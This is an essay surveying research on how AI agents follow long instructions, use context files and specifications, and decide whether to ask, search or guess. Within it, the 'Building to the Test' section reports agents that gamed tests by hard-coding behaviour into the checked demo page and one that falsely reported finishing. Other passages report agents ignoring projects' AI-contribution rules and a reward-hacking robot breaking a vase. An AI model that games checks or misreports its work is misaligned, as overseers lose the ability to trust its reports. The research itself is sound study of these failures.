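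Leaving a requirement out of the instructions because the model already meets it is risky, since the next version may not. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write answers that readers could skim.

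Models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt states many of them. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When a prompt stated 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, so it missed nearly three per answer. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 79.7%.

If GPT-4o's success rate fell evenly as requirements were added, each addition lowered the rate for every other stated requirement by about 0.76 percentage points ((98.7 − 85.0) / 18). The nineteenth therefore lowered the rates for the other 18 by a combined total of about 14 points. By this rough estimate, it is worth adding a requirement for a visa warning the model would almost never give otherwise, but not for a summary it would write anyway.

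Yang and colleagues built a method that makes this choice automatically. Let *rᵢ* be 1 if the prompt states requirement *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *f*(*r*) be the average rate at which the model meets all the requirements, stated or not. The method looks for the selection with the highest score:

*r*\* = arg max *f*(*r*), with *r* ∈ {0, 1}ⁿ

Nineteen requirements allow 2¹⁹ = 524,288 selections, far too many to test. The method tries nine, using the scores so far to choose each one. With Llama 3.3 70B, it raised the average score by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by 41–45%. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, which improved by 8.7 points, while the other two jobs improved by 1.9 and 0.7. A second method, which used the same checks to reword and reorder the prompt, gained 5.8 points. The 4.8-point gain that Yang and colleagues report is the average for the two methods.

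Both methods need a list of the requirements and a way to check each one. They help writers who already know what they want and have to decide how much of it to write down.

### Has the limit moved?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models can follow far more instructions if the instructions are simple. The monitoring company Arize repeated a 2025 test in which a model writes a business report that must include the exact words on a list. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that models from May 2026 started to omit words when the list reached around 2,000, compared with around 200 to 300 for models from a year earlier. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on most lists of up to 5,000. The article treats this test as a measure of instruction following in general, but a model only has to include each word once, whereas a rule about tone or length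 applies to the whole text.

The limit is much lower when the rules are varied. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 rules from a pool of 36 types, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. An answer passed only if it met every rule. GPT-5.5 fell below a 50% pass rate at seven rules and Claude Opus 4.7 at six. Twelve of the models fell below 50% at three rules or fewer.

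Within each model, failing one rule made failing another only slightly more likely, so the chance of following every rule was roughly the product of the chances of following each one. Asking a model to plan its answer first didn't raise the limit, and letting it correct itself or try five times added only one or two rules. Some of the scores are odd, though. GPT-5.4 Pro met fewer individual rules than Llama 3.1 70B, a much older and smaller model, so the set-up may have put some models at a disadvantage.

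Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used rules of intermediate difficulty. Five concerned the essay's length, paragraphs, punctuation, opening and closing, and the rest named words to include or avoid. The last column of this table shows how reliably Claude Sonnet 5 would have to follow each rule to get these results, if its mistakes were independent:

| Rules | Answers that met all of them | Implied success per rule |
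|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 24% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | – |

If the model had followed each rule as reliably as it did when given ten, 77% of its answers would have met all 40 (0.938⁴). The greater number of rules therefore explains only part of the decline. The model also followed each rule less reliably, perhaps partly because a short essay has little room for dozens of required words.

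Models follow rules more easily when each rule applies to only one part of a document. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) tested models on writing documents under up to 80 constraints, most of which concerned a single section ("write this part in German"). GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 on these documents. It scored only 0.71 on documents without an outline, which had far fewer constraints, but each applied to the whole text. No model, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored above 0.85 on the documents without an outline. A language model graded many of the constraints and often disagreed with human graders, so the gap between the two kinds of document is more informative than the exact scores.

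People often add instructions to a request as they go along. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on constructed conversations in which users state one to three format rules over four to ten messages. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all the rules in 48.4% of conversations. The rules are deliberately awkward, but a strong model had solved each task at least once in eight attempts. Most models passed about a third as often with three rules as with one. Longer conversations were no harder, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones.

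None of these four studies of varied rules covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better. By mid-2026, models no longer had much trouble with a long list of simple items, but they could still break one of a handful of demanding rules.

### What context files add

To avoid repeating instructions, developers put them in a context file such as AGENTS.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested these files with four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no such file, and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted the tasks without a context file and with a model-generated one. On the 138 tasks, it also used the developers' own file.

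| File | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, popular projects | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Written by a model, lesser-known projects | −2 points | +23% |
| Written by developers, lesser-known projects | +2.4 points | up to +19% |

None of the three changes in success is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The difference between them makes sense if a model that summarises a project mostly records what another agent could learn from the code. Nearly all the files that three of the four models generated contained a project overview, yet agents with a file didn't reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

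The agents did follow the context files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to what agents can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

The experiment probably understates how much a good instruction file can help. A model had rewritten the 138 task descriptions to include the expected behaviour and a precise specification, which most real requests lack. The tests also checked only whether the code worked, so an agent that learned the project's naming rules from the file would not have scored higher for following them.

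Other studies, however, found that these files can make agents more efficient. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that agents with a file produced 20% less output and finished 20% sooner on average. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), which tested two agents on three Python projects, found no measurable gain in correctness, though it could have missed a gain of less than 10 to 15 points. One way of supplying the files did reduce wasted test runs. The effect on time and output may therefore depend on whether a file leads an agent to do extra work or spares it from searching for information.

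The length of an instruction file seems to matter less than developers assume. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with a file that told the agent to start every function with the comment "// @tracked". The agent complied about as often with a 500-line file as with a 25-line one, and the rule's position in the file made no detectable difference. The odds of compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code, by about 5.6% with each function, although not steadily. McMillan noticed this pattern only after collecting the data.

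That may explain why the agents in SWE-INTERACT forgot requirements while the models in ComplexIF did not. The agents wrote a lot of code between hearing a requirement and finishing the job, whereas the models only had to write the last reply in a conversation.

Which rules a file contains may also matter less than one would hope. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes earlier research in which randomly chosen rules did about as well as rules people had selected, and the only rules that improved performance on their own were explicit prohibitions. Still, the right information can make a large difference. On the business tasks in *FDE-Gym* (2026), withholding the constraints lowered the scores of three leading models by 0.28, where a score of 0.8 counts as solving the task.

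### Writing the specification first

Some developers go further and prepare a specification for each new feature before the agent starts coding. With tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro, they work through a series of documents, typically a specification, a design and a list of tasks. The agent usually drafts each document, the developer corrects it, and the agent then writes the code. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* counts more than 470,000 specification files in public projects on GitHub, 92% of them from 2026.

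The case for this practice is that agents remove much of what made specifications fail before. An agent can draft a specification in minutes and read ordinary language, so nobody has to spend months writing one or learn a formal notation. Unlike instructions in a chat, a specification file remains after the session ends, so colleagues can review it and the next agent can read it. A developer can also correct a wrong assumption in one sentence of the draft before the agent writes a thousand lines of code based on it.

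Most of the 21 practitioners interviewed for the study agreed that specifications made agents more reliable. They reported less rework and said agents could finish larger tasks with less supervision. In a few organisations, the specifications also helped people understand one another. One product owner told a developer, "Now I see what my developers are doing."

These are the impressions of people who chose the method, and eight of the 21 had built tools for it. They couldn't separate its effect from the effect of better models, which arrived at the same time. One team compared it with direct prompting and reported on Reddit that it used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) and took about twice as long. The team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". Practitioners mostly use the method for large features and skip it for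 bug fixes and small changes.

It's also unclear whether the benefit comes from the agent reading the specification or from the developer writing it. Some interviewees said that drafting a specification showed them what they wanted. If that is the main benefit, a developer who wrote one and then threw it away would gain nearly as much. The study proposes an experiment comparing an agent that receives the specification, an agent that doesn't receive it even though the developer wrote one, and an agent whose developer never wrote one.

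Keeping the documents correct remains hard. Suppose a specification says that users are logged out after 30 minutes, and a later change to the code makes it 60. If nobody updates the specification, the next agent may change the time back. A check can detect the mismatch, but a person has to decide whether the code or the specification is right.

### Tests as instructions

Developers can also give an agent tests to pass. A test for the TSV complaint might look like this:

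`assert load_tsv("rat\t 12 ", trimStrings=False) == ["rat", " 12 "]`

The test loads a row with two cells, separated by a tab (written \t), and requires the spaces around "12" to be kept. That requirement is unambiguous, but a patch would also pass if it kept the spaces when trimStrings was on, or if it changed how CSV files load. A second test with trimStrings=True would catch the first mistake and a CSV test would catch the second, but only if somebody thought to write them.

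A formal statement can cover more cases than a test. A *precondition* describes what must be true before a piece of code runs, and a *postcondition* describes what must be true afterward. One postcondition could be that, with trimStrings off, every cell equals the text between its tabs. This covers all possible rows, but still not CSV files. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) had an agent write down such conditions before it wrote tests. On a set of real bugs from Google, the share its tests caught was 9.8 percentage points higher than for an agent that skipped this step.

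Tests and other automatic checks can improve compliance with instructions. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* reports that one project turned written instructions into checks that a program could run, and compliance rose from 67.0% to 88.3%. But an agent may neglect anything the checks leave out, even if the instructions mention it.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table and asked them to rebuild it for a different programming framework. The instructions required reusable components and explicitly ruled out a one-piece demonstration. The original program served as the specification, so any question about behaviour had an answer. Even so, agents without access to the researchers' 222 tests passed only 148 to 189 of them.

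In another 12 runs, agents could use the tests while they worked. The 11 agents that did so each passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of those runs, the agent put some of the behaviour directly into the demonstration page that the tests examined, while the matching parts of the library were missing or unused. One agent delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library and reported that it had finished. The experiment covers one task and two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The Claude agent bypassed the library much less often.

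Having agents write the tests themselves doesn't solve the problem yet. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave agents the specifications of 165 applications and asked for complete sets of tests. It then ran those tests on faulty versions of each application, each of which violated a single requirement. The best agent's tests caught 55% of the faults, and four of the six agents caught fewer than 40%. The agents had mostly understood the specifications, since 88% of their tests were valid on average, but they didn't test enough of the requirements.

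### Three limits

A long set of instructions can fail because the reader misses items. Better models miss fewer, as the word lists show, and automatic checks can catch some of those they still miss.

Longer instructions can also fail because they conflict with each other. Yang and colleagues found that making product descriptions easy to skim clashed with other formatting requirements. Each new rule can conflict with every earlier one, so 20 rules form 190 pairs that could conflict, and 40 rules form 780. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) lists conflicting instructions among six common faults in developers' rule files.

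Conflicts between instructions are easy to overlook because an agent may simply follow one and break the other. In some of McMillan's sessions, a second file prohibited ordinary comments inside functions, which is where the "@tracked" comment had to go. Compliance with the "@tracked" rule didn't measurably change, but each time the agent obeyed that rule, it broke the other one.

Instructions from different people can also clash. Some open-source projects refuse contributions from AI or reserve certain steps for humans. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), no agent gave up its contribution or left such a step to a human unless the researchers steered it towards the rules. A more capable model may be better at noticing and pointing out a conflict, but it can't follow both instructions, so someone with the necessary authority has to choose between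 them.

The remaining limit is that writers can't include requirements they don't know about. Someone who has never thought about visas won't mention them in a prompt for a travel adviser, however long the prompt is and however well the model reads it. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still takes a human, even with automatic test generation.

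Better models can help indirectly. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest requirements, and people then picked the ones that mattered, which is easier than thinking of them unprompted. An agent's draft specification can help in the same way if the requester reads it closely. But most of the tool users interviewed for the study of specification-first development read their specifications only in part or left the review to other agents. When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three, and the tests will then pass despite the error.

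## When should an agent ask, investigate or guess?

While clearing a full disk, an agent finds a folder of invoices from 2019 that its instructions don't mention. It can search the owner's mail for a reason to keep them, ask him, or guess from the date that they can be deleted. Searching may turn up nothing, asking interrupts him, and guessing could delete invoices he needs.

### Matching the method to the gap

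Requirements engineers have several ways of finding out what people want, and each suits a different gap. Agents can do something similar in each case:

| What is missing | What an analyst does | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Something the requester could say | Interviews them | Ask a specific question |
| A habit the requester no longer notices | Watches them work | Read old files and the history of changes |
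| A choice the requester has not made | Builds a rough prototype | Show a draft, or two versions to choose from |
| A rule somebody has written down | Reads manuals, contracts and laws | Read the project's documents, tests and settings |

One question revealed the art historian's paper archive, but researchers learned about the surveyors' coffee with the captain by going aboard the ship. An agent can't do that, but habits often leave traces in files. If the disk's owner starts each contract by copying an old one, the two will share whole paragraphs. These traces show what someone did but not always why, and phone calls don't leave any.

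Agents' clearest advantage over analysts is in drafting. A prototype that once took a team weeks may take an agent minutes, so the agent can build two and let the requester pick one.

### A hundred jobs from Upwork

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how much agents recover by asking questions. They based 100 tasks on software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The agent receives an incomplete request and some files, and it can question a simulated client without limit. It then builds the software without further help and passes only if the result meets every test.

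GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% of the tasks. For two of the weaker models, Li and colleagues also varied how much the agent could find out:

| Model | No questions | After questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between the first and last columns for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. As the history of software projects suggested, questions recover some but not all of what is missing. The losses are much larger than in RealSWE, where agents could look up many missing details in an existing project.

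The results without questions look worse than they should. The tests start each program, give it data and read its output, so they rely on details such as the name of a command or an output field. The request leaves some of these details out. An agent could build a booking system that the client would have liked and fail because it named a field "date" when the test requires "day". Li and colleagues told the agents to ask about such details, so part of the rise from 6% to 49% comes from learning how the tests would run the program, which a real client might not care about.

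Requiring every test to pass also magnifies small differences. GPT-5.6 Luna still met 37.5% of the individual requirements without asking questions, compared with 82.7% after asking and 93.2% when it had complete requirements. Tasks have about five requirements, so if the model met or missed each one independently, the last two figures would give pass rates of 39% (0.827⁵) and 70% (0.932⁵). The actual rates were 49% and 75%.

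The simulated client knows the answer to every question about the requirements, and a second model checks its replies before the agent sees them. That model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and more than half of those 561 were wrong. Real clients don't know every answer. They may misremember something, may not have decided yet, or may take a week to reply, and nobody corrects their answers before the agent sees them. But the simulated client is less helpful when an agent asks for all the requirements at once. It only asks which part the agent wants to discuss, whereas a real client might forward a ten-page document.

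The agents decided when to stop asking questions, and they tended to stop early. By then the client had fully explained, on average, between 34% and 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra still passed two-thirds of the tasks, so the agents must have worked out other requirements from the files or from partial answers. But the last column of the table suggests that more questions would have helped, at least for the two weaker models. Even on requirements that the client had explained completely, the agents got 3% to 6% of answers wrong when Li and colleagues quizzed them later.

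### Asking before the work has gone too far

Li and colleagues also studied the original conversations between clients and freelancers. On average, 69.2% of the requirements that clients revealed after the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, measured by time. A freelancer who asked early could probably have learned most of them before doing much work. But the message dates don't show when building began, so clients may have discovered some of the later requirements by looking at results.

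Letting an agent ask questions at any time can make it do worse. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues let the two weaker models keep questioning the client while writing code. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate was 26%, compared with 49% when it had to finish asking first, and GLM-5.3 Flash's was 13%, compared with 39%. Both models also answered questions about the requirements less accurately at the end. They may have confused their early assumptions with what the client told them later, or they may have started coding before they had asked enough.

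Earlier research found a similar weakness in conversations without tools. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same information either in one message or in pieces over several messages. Performance was on average 39% lower when the information came in pieces. Models that took a wrong turn early in a conversation usually didn't recover.

Later studies suggest that training can largely remove this weakness. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to models misreading what the user wants, not to a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, describe how a model fills in missing details with its own assumptions and then sticks to them. They first trained five small open models to wait or ask for what was missing. This made the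 models put off answering too often, so they then trained each one to answer as it would have if all the information had come in one message. On school maths problems, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message accuracy.

Spreading instructions over several messages doesn't always hurt performance. When *FronTalk* (2026) had models build web pages, GPT-4o did better with instructions given this way, while Qwen3-Coder-480B did better with everything at once. But larger and newer models can have trouble when requirements come in stages, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in SWE-INTERACT.

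How long an agent can wait before asking depends on what is missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it at a chosen point in the work. The table shows the share of tasks agents solved at least once in three attempts, on a benchmark of short jobs with software tools. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what to deliver, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

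| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. The table only weakly supports this, because 36% is barely better than 33% and each figure comes from at most 28 combinations of task and model.

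They explain the decline with a simple bound. Let *C*(*t*) be the share of the work done by time *t* that depends on the missing information, and let *V*(*t*) be the value of receiving it then. If the agent can't undo that work,

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

An agent that doesn't know whether "quarterly" means calendar or fiscal quarters may build a table on the wrong dates. If 80% of its work depends on the dates by the time it gets an answer, that answer is at most a fifth as useful as it would have been at the start.

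When Gulati and colleagues let agents choose when to ask, the agents usually asked late, if they asked at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### The cost of a question and the cost of a mistake

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of a question. If the requester's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

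*p* × *L* > *c*

The table applies this rule with made-up values, measured in minutes of the requester's time:

| Decision | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *c* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to call a new file | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | Guess |
| Which time zone defines a day in a sales report | 30% | 60 | 18 | 3 | Ask |
| Which old drafts to move to a folder the owner can restore from | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | Guess |
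| Which old drafts to delete for good | 10% | 1,200 | 120 | 3 | Ask |

The agent is least sure about the file name but shouldn't ask about it, because the requester can rename a file in a minute. A rule based on confidence alone, such as "ask if you are less than 80% sure", would get two of these four decisions wrong. It would make the agent ask about the name and delete the drafts without asking. Both rules let the agent move the drafts. Both also make it ask about the time zone, but the confidence rule does so only because the agent's 70% confidence is below the limit.

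People seem to weigh both their uncertainty about a request and the seriousness of a mistake, though not equally. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked about 120 people how they would respond to requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" On a scale of 0 to 100, people rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask a question when there were two cabinets instead of one. Their ratings rose only about 4 points when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door rather than opening the wrong cabinet. These situations were imagined, and people may be more careful when the consequences are real.

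An answer may still leave a chance *p*′ of a wrong result, so the agent should ask when (*p* − *p*′) × *L* > *c*. If the requester hasn't decided what they want, their answer may leave *p*′ almost as high as *p*, and a draft is then more useful than a question.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version of the rule. Their agent lists what the user might want and estimates how likely each possibility is. For each question it might ask, it estimates how much the answer would improve its final choice, on average. It asks the best question if that gain exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts. They tested the agent on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, choosing flights and shopping online. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty, it matched or beat the best alternatives, including confidence thresholds tuned by hand.

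In the general version, a question has zero gain if every possible answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the agent is. *CONTRA* (2026) applies a similar test to coding agents by collecting many possible questions and keeping those whose answers would change the code.

### When to look first

Searching is another way to reduce the chance of a wrong guess. Suppose a search costs *s* and finds the answer with probability *r*, and the agent would otherwise ask. Searching first saves the question with probability *r*, so it is worthwhile when

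*s* < *r* × *c*

If a question takes 3 minutes of the requester's time and a search has a 50% chance of answering it, the agent should be willing to spend up to 1.5 minutes searching first. An agent that can open OpenRefine's tests in seconds should therefore read them before asking a maintainer about CSV files.

Each failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records, so the next search is less likely to succeed. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, consider an answer that has a 60% chance of being in the records, where each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, and with each failure the chance for the next search falls, to 21%, then 14%, then 8%.

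How long an agent should keep searching before it asks depends on how disruptive the interruption would be. In one of their examples, each period of delay carries a penalty of 1 and each search a penalty of 0.1. The agent should ask immediately if the penalty for interrupting the person is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8.

An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for a reply, whereas searching takes time away from it. A purchasing agent that still has prices to compare might ask its manager about delivery times at once, while one with nothing else to do might check earlier orders first. Wang and colleagues assume that answers are always correct and that the agent already knows what it is missing, so their model applies only after the agent has noticed a gap.

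### Actions that cannot be undone

The two rows about old drafts in the table of decisions differ only in whether the owner can get a file back. The agent should ask whenever *p* exceeds *c*/*L*, which is 60% (3/5) when he can restore the draft but only 0.25% (3/1,200) when he has to write it again. In the second case, the agent would have to be at least 99.75% sure to delete the drafts without asking.

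Few agents can judge their own reliability that precisely. It is often easier to make a mistake easy to undo, for example by moving files instead of deleting them, working on a copy of the code, or saving an email as a draft. The agent can then guess, and the requester can correct it later. This can have drawbacks, since files in a recovery folder still take up space on a full disk. Some actions, such as sending the email, have no reversible version.

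### Gaps the agent does not suspect

All of these calculations use the agent's own estimate of *p*. If the agent doesn't suspect that anything is missing, it sets *p* at or near zero, and *p* × *L* is tiny however bad the mistake would be. The agents that deleted old interview recordings from a simulated phone treated the 90-day limit as the whole rule. They had no doubts about it, so a better formula wouldn't have saved the two recordings the user still needed.

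*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested whether agents notice missing information. GPT-4o shortened 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages. Each agent received either a complete or a shortened report and was told it could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened reports. When told that questions were critical to success, it asked none on only 18%, and it asked unnecessary questions on only 3% of the complete reports.

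With the same encouragement, Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything, while Llama 3.1 70B asked about more than 90% of the reports, whether they were complete or not. The missing details should have been fairly easy to notice, because the shortened reports were vaguer than most incomplete reports that people write. All these models are now old. The newer ones in *SWE-Clar* asked many useful questions, but they were following instructions to ask, so the results don't show whether they would have noticed the gaps unprompted.

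Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half coding tasks and half database questions. In one database question, the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races without being told how short a quick stop is. The agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the hidden gaps.

With all the information, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the coding tasks at least once in three attempts. When they had to ask for it, they did far worse:

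| Model | Database gaps resolved | Database tasks solved | Coding gaps resolved | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 39% | 35% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 35% | 36% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 17% | 27% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 5% | 24% | 2% |

The share of tasks solved understates how often agents succeed in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. The share of gaps resolved is more informative, and even by that measure these models missed most of the gaps in the coding tasks. Coding may be harder in this respect because models know so many common practices that they can always make a plausible guess.

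The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, so being able to ask hardly changed their results. Claude Opus 4.6 often did notice, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. An agent like that might benefit from a rule for what to do when it is stuck, whereas one that never notices a gap needs something that makes it check for missing information.

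Looking at the files and data helps agents notice gaps. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the text of the database tasks, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. For example, the phrase "quick pit stops" seems clear until someone searches the data for a definition. Exploring also improves the questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder, when required to ask, started asking immediately and needed six questions to learn about as much.

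An agent can investigate first and still ask early, because it can read files, run searches and draft a plan without changing anything. If it asks after that and before its first change, it knows enough to ask good questions and has little work to redo.

An agent can't find some requirements in the files, particularly for new software, but it can use a checklist to ask about them. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, built an interviewing agent called OntoAgent that works through a tree of website topics, with interaction, content and style as the main branches. Search, for example, falls under interaction, and filters and sorting fall under search. The agent starts with the topics closest to the request, reorders them after each answer, and drops a branch if the user says it isn't needed.

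They tested it on 101 simulated website projects. GPT-5.1 without special instructions brought out 13% of the unstated requirements, the best earlier method brought out 52%, and OntoAgent brought out 69%. Nearly all of its advantage over the best earlier method came from style, meaning how the site should look:

| Method | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
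| Best earlier method | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 74% | 64% | 55% |

Unprompted, the model almost never asked about appearance, although most people who order a website have opinions about how it looks. Its training data presumably included plenty of text about web design, so it probably had the knowledge to discuss the subject but no cue to raise it.

The test favours OntoAgent, however. The tree's three main branches came from experts, and they match the three categories the benchmark uses for hidden requirements. The project descriptions used to fill in the tree also came from the same collection as the test projects, although the two sets didn't overlap. A checklist for websites won't cover an art historian's paper archive, and writing the main headings for a field takes someone who knows it well.

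An agent can also ask before every irreversible action, even when it has no doubts. Suppose one disk clean-up in 200 would destroy something that takes 20 hours to recreate, an average loss of 6 minutes per clean-up (1,200 minutes/200). Before deleting anything, the agent could show the owner a list of the files, which takes him 2 minutes to read. If he would spot the important one half the time, reading the list saves 3 minutes on average and is worth doing. It saves nothing if he gets used to such lists and approves them unread.

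## How can unstated expectations be taught to an agent?

An agent that asks about every gap in its instructions soon becomes a nuisance, so it has to know many expectations before it starts a task. People who sign contracts have a similar problem, because they can't write down everything they expect from each other. Economists and lawyers have studied how contracts work despite these gaps.

### What contracts leave out

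Economists call a contract *complete* if it settles what each side must do and receive in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete contract doesn't settle what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

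A contract may leave out an event such as a hurricane because nobody thought of it, but gaps can also be deliberate. A clause about a rare event may cost more to draft than it is worth, or a court may be unable to check whether the event happened. The two sides may also plan to renegotiate once they know more, much as a requester may put off a decision until he has seen a draft.

People still sign such contracts because law and custom fill many of the gaps with *implied terms*. In most of the United States, a merchant who sells goods automatically promises that they are fit for ordinary use, unless the contract excludes that promise. A buyer can refuse rotten peas even if the contract has no term about their condition.

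Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare contracts with *reward functions*, formulas that score an AI system's actions so that it can learn to score higher. In their example, which comes from earlier research, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned its route when the room was empty, but a vase now stands in the way. Suppose each box takes 10 seconds by the direct route and 12 by a detour around the vase. The reward function doesn't include vases, so the robot scores 20% more by knocking the vase over, because it can move 360 boxes an hour instead of 300.

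A human mover who was paid by the box would walk around a vase in her path even if her contract didn't mention vases, because she would expect to have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a similar ability to predict which actions a community would condemn, and to weigh that against taking them. They advise against building in a fixed set of norms, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment for badly injured patients, nobody would care about the vase, unless the patients believe that it is sacred and that breaking it will make recovery less likely.

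They proposed this as research but did not test it. Language models now learn in training that people dislike broken vases, but not that a particular vase belonged to its owner's grandmother. A mover who isn't sure what a vase is worth also has a reason to ask, since she may have to pay for it if it breaks. An agent doesn't have to pay for its mistakes, so its developers have to train it to be careful.

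### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec is a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company announced a new version in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which calls for good judgement in situations that instructions don't address. In the new version, OpenAI asks models to follow relevant social and professional norms and explains how to use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

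*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI that warns against two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases that its users "did not fully anticipate". But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's regret as a decision the user has made.

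Anthropic gives its Claude models similar guidance in the constitution it published in January 2026, asking them to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to "unstated standards". For instance, a developer whose project is in Python shouldn't have to ask for the fix to be in Python. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic relies on character.

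Advice at this level leaves open how far an agent may go in a particular task. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) required the model and the user to agree on which goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, with flights, transport and a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking, the assistant repeats the plan and adds a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline, which the user hadn't mentioned and can now correct.

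That version also told models to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and users could not override this rule. Mowshowitz reports that in the new version users can override it if they do so explicitly. This gives more weight to a user's stated wishes, but the default still matters for everything the user doesn't mention.

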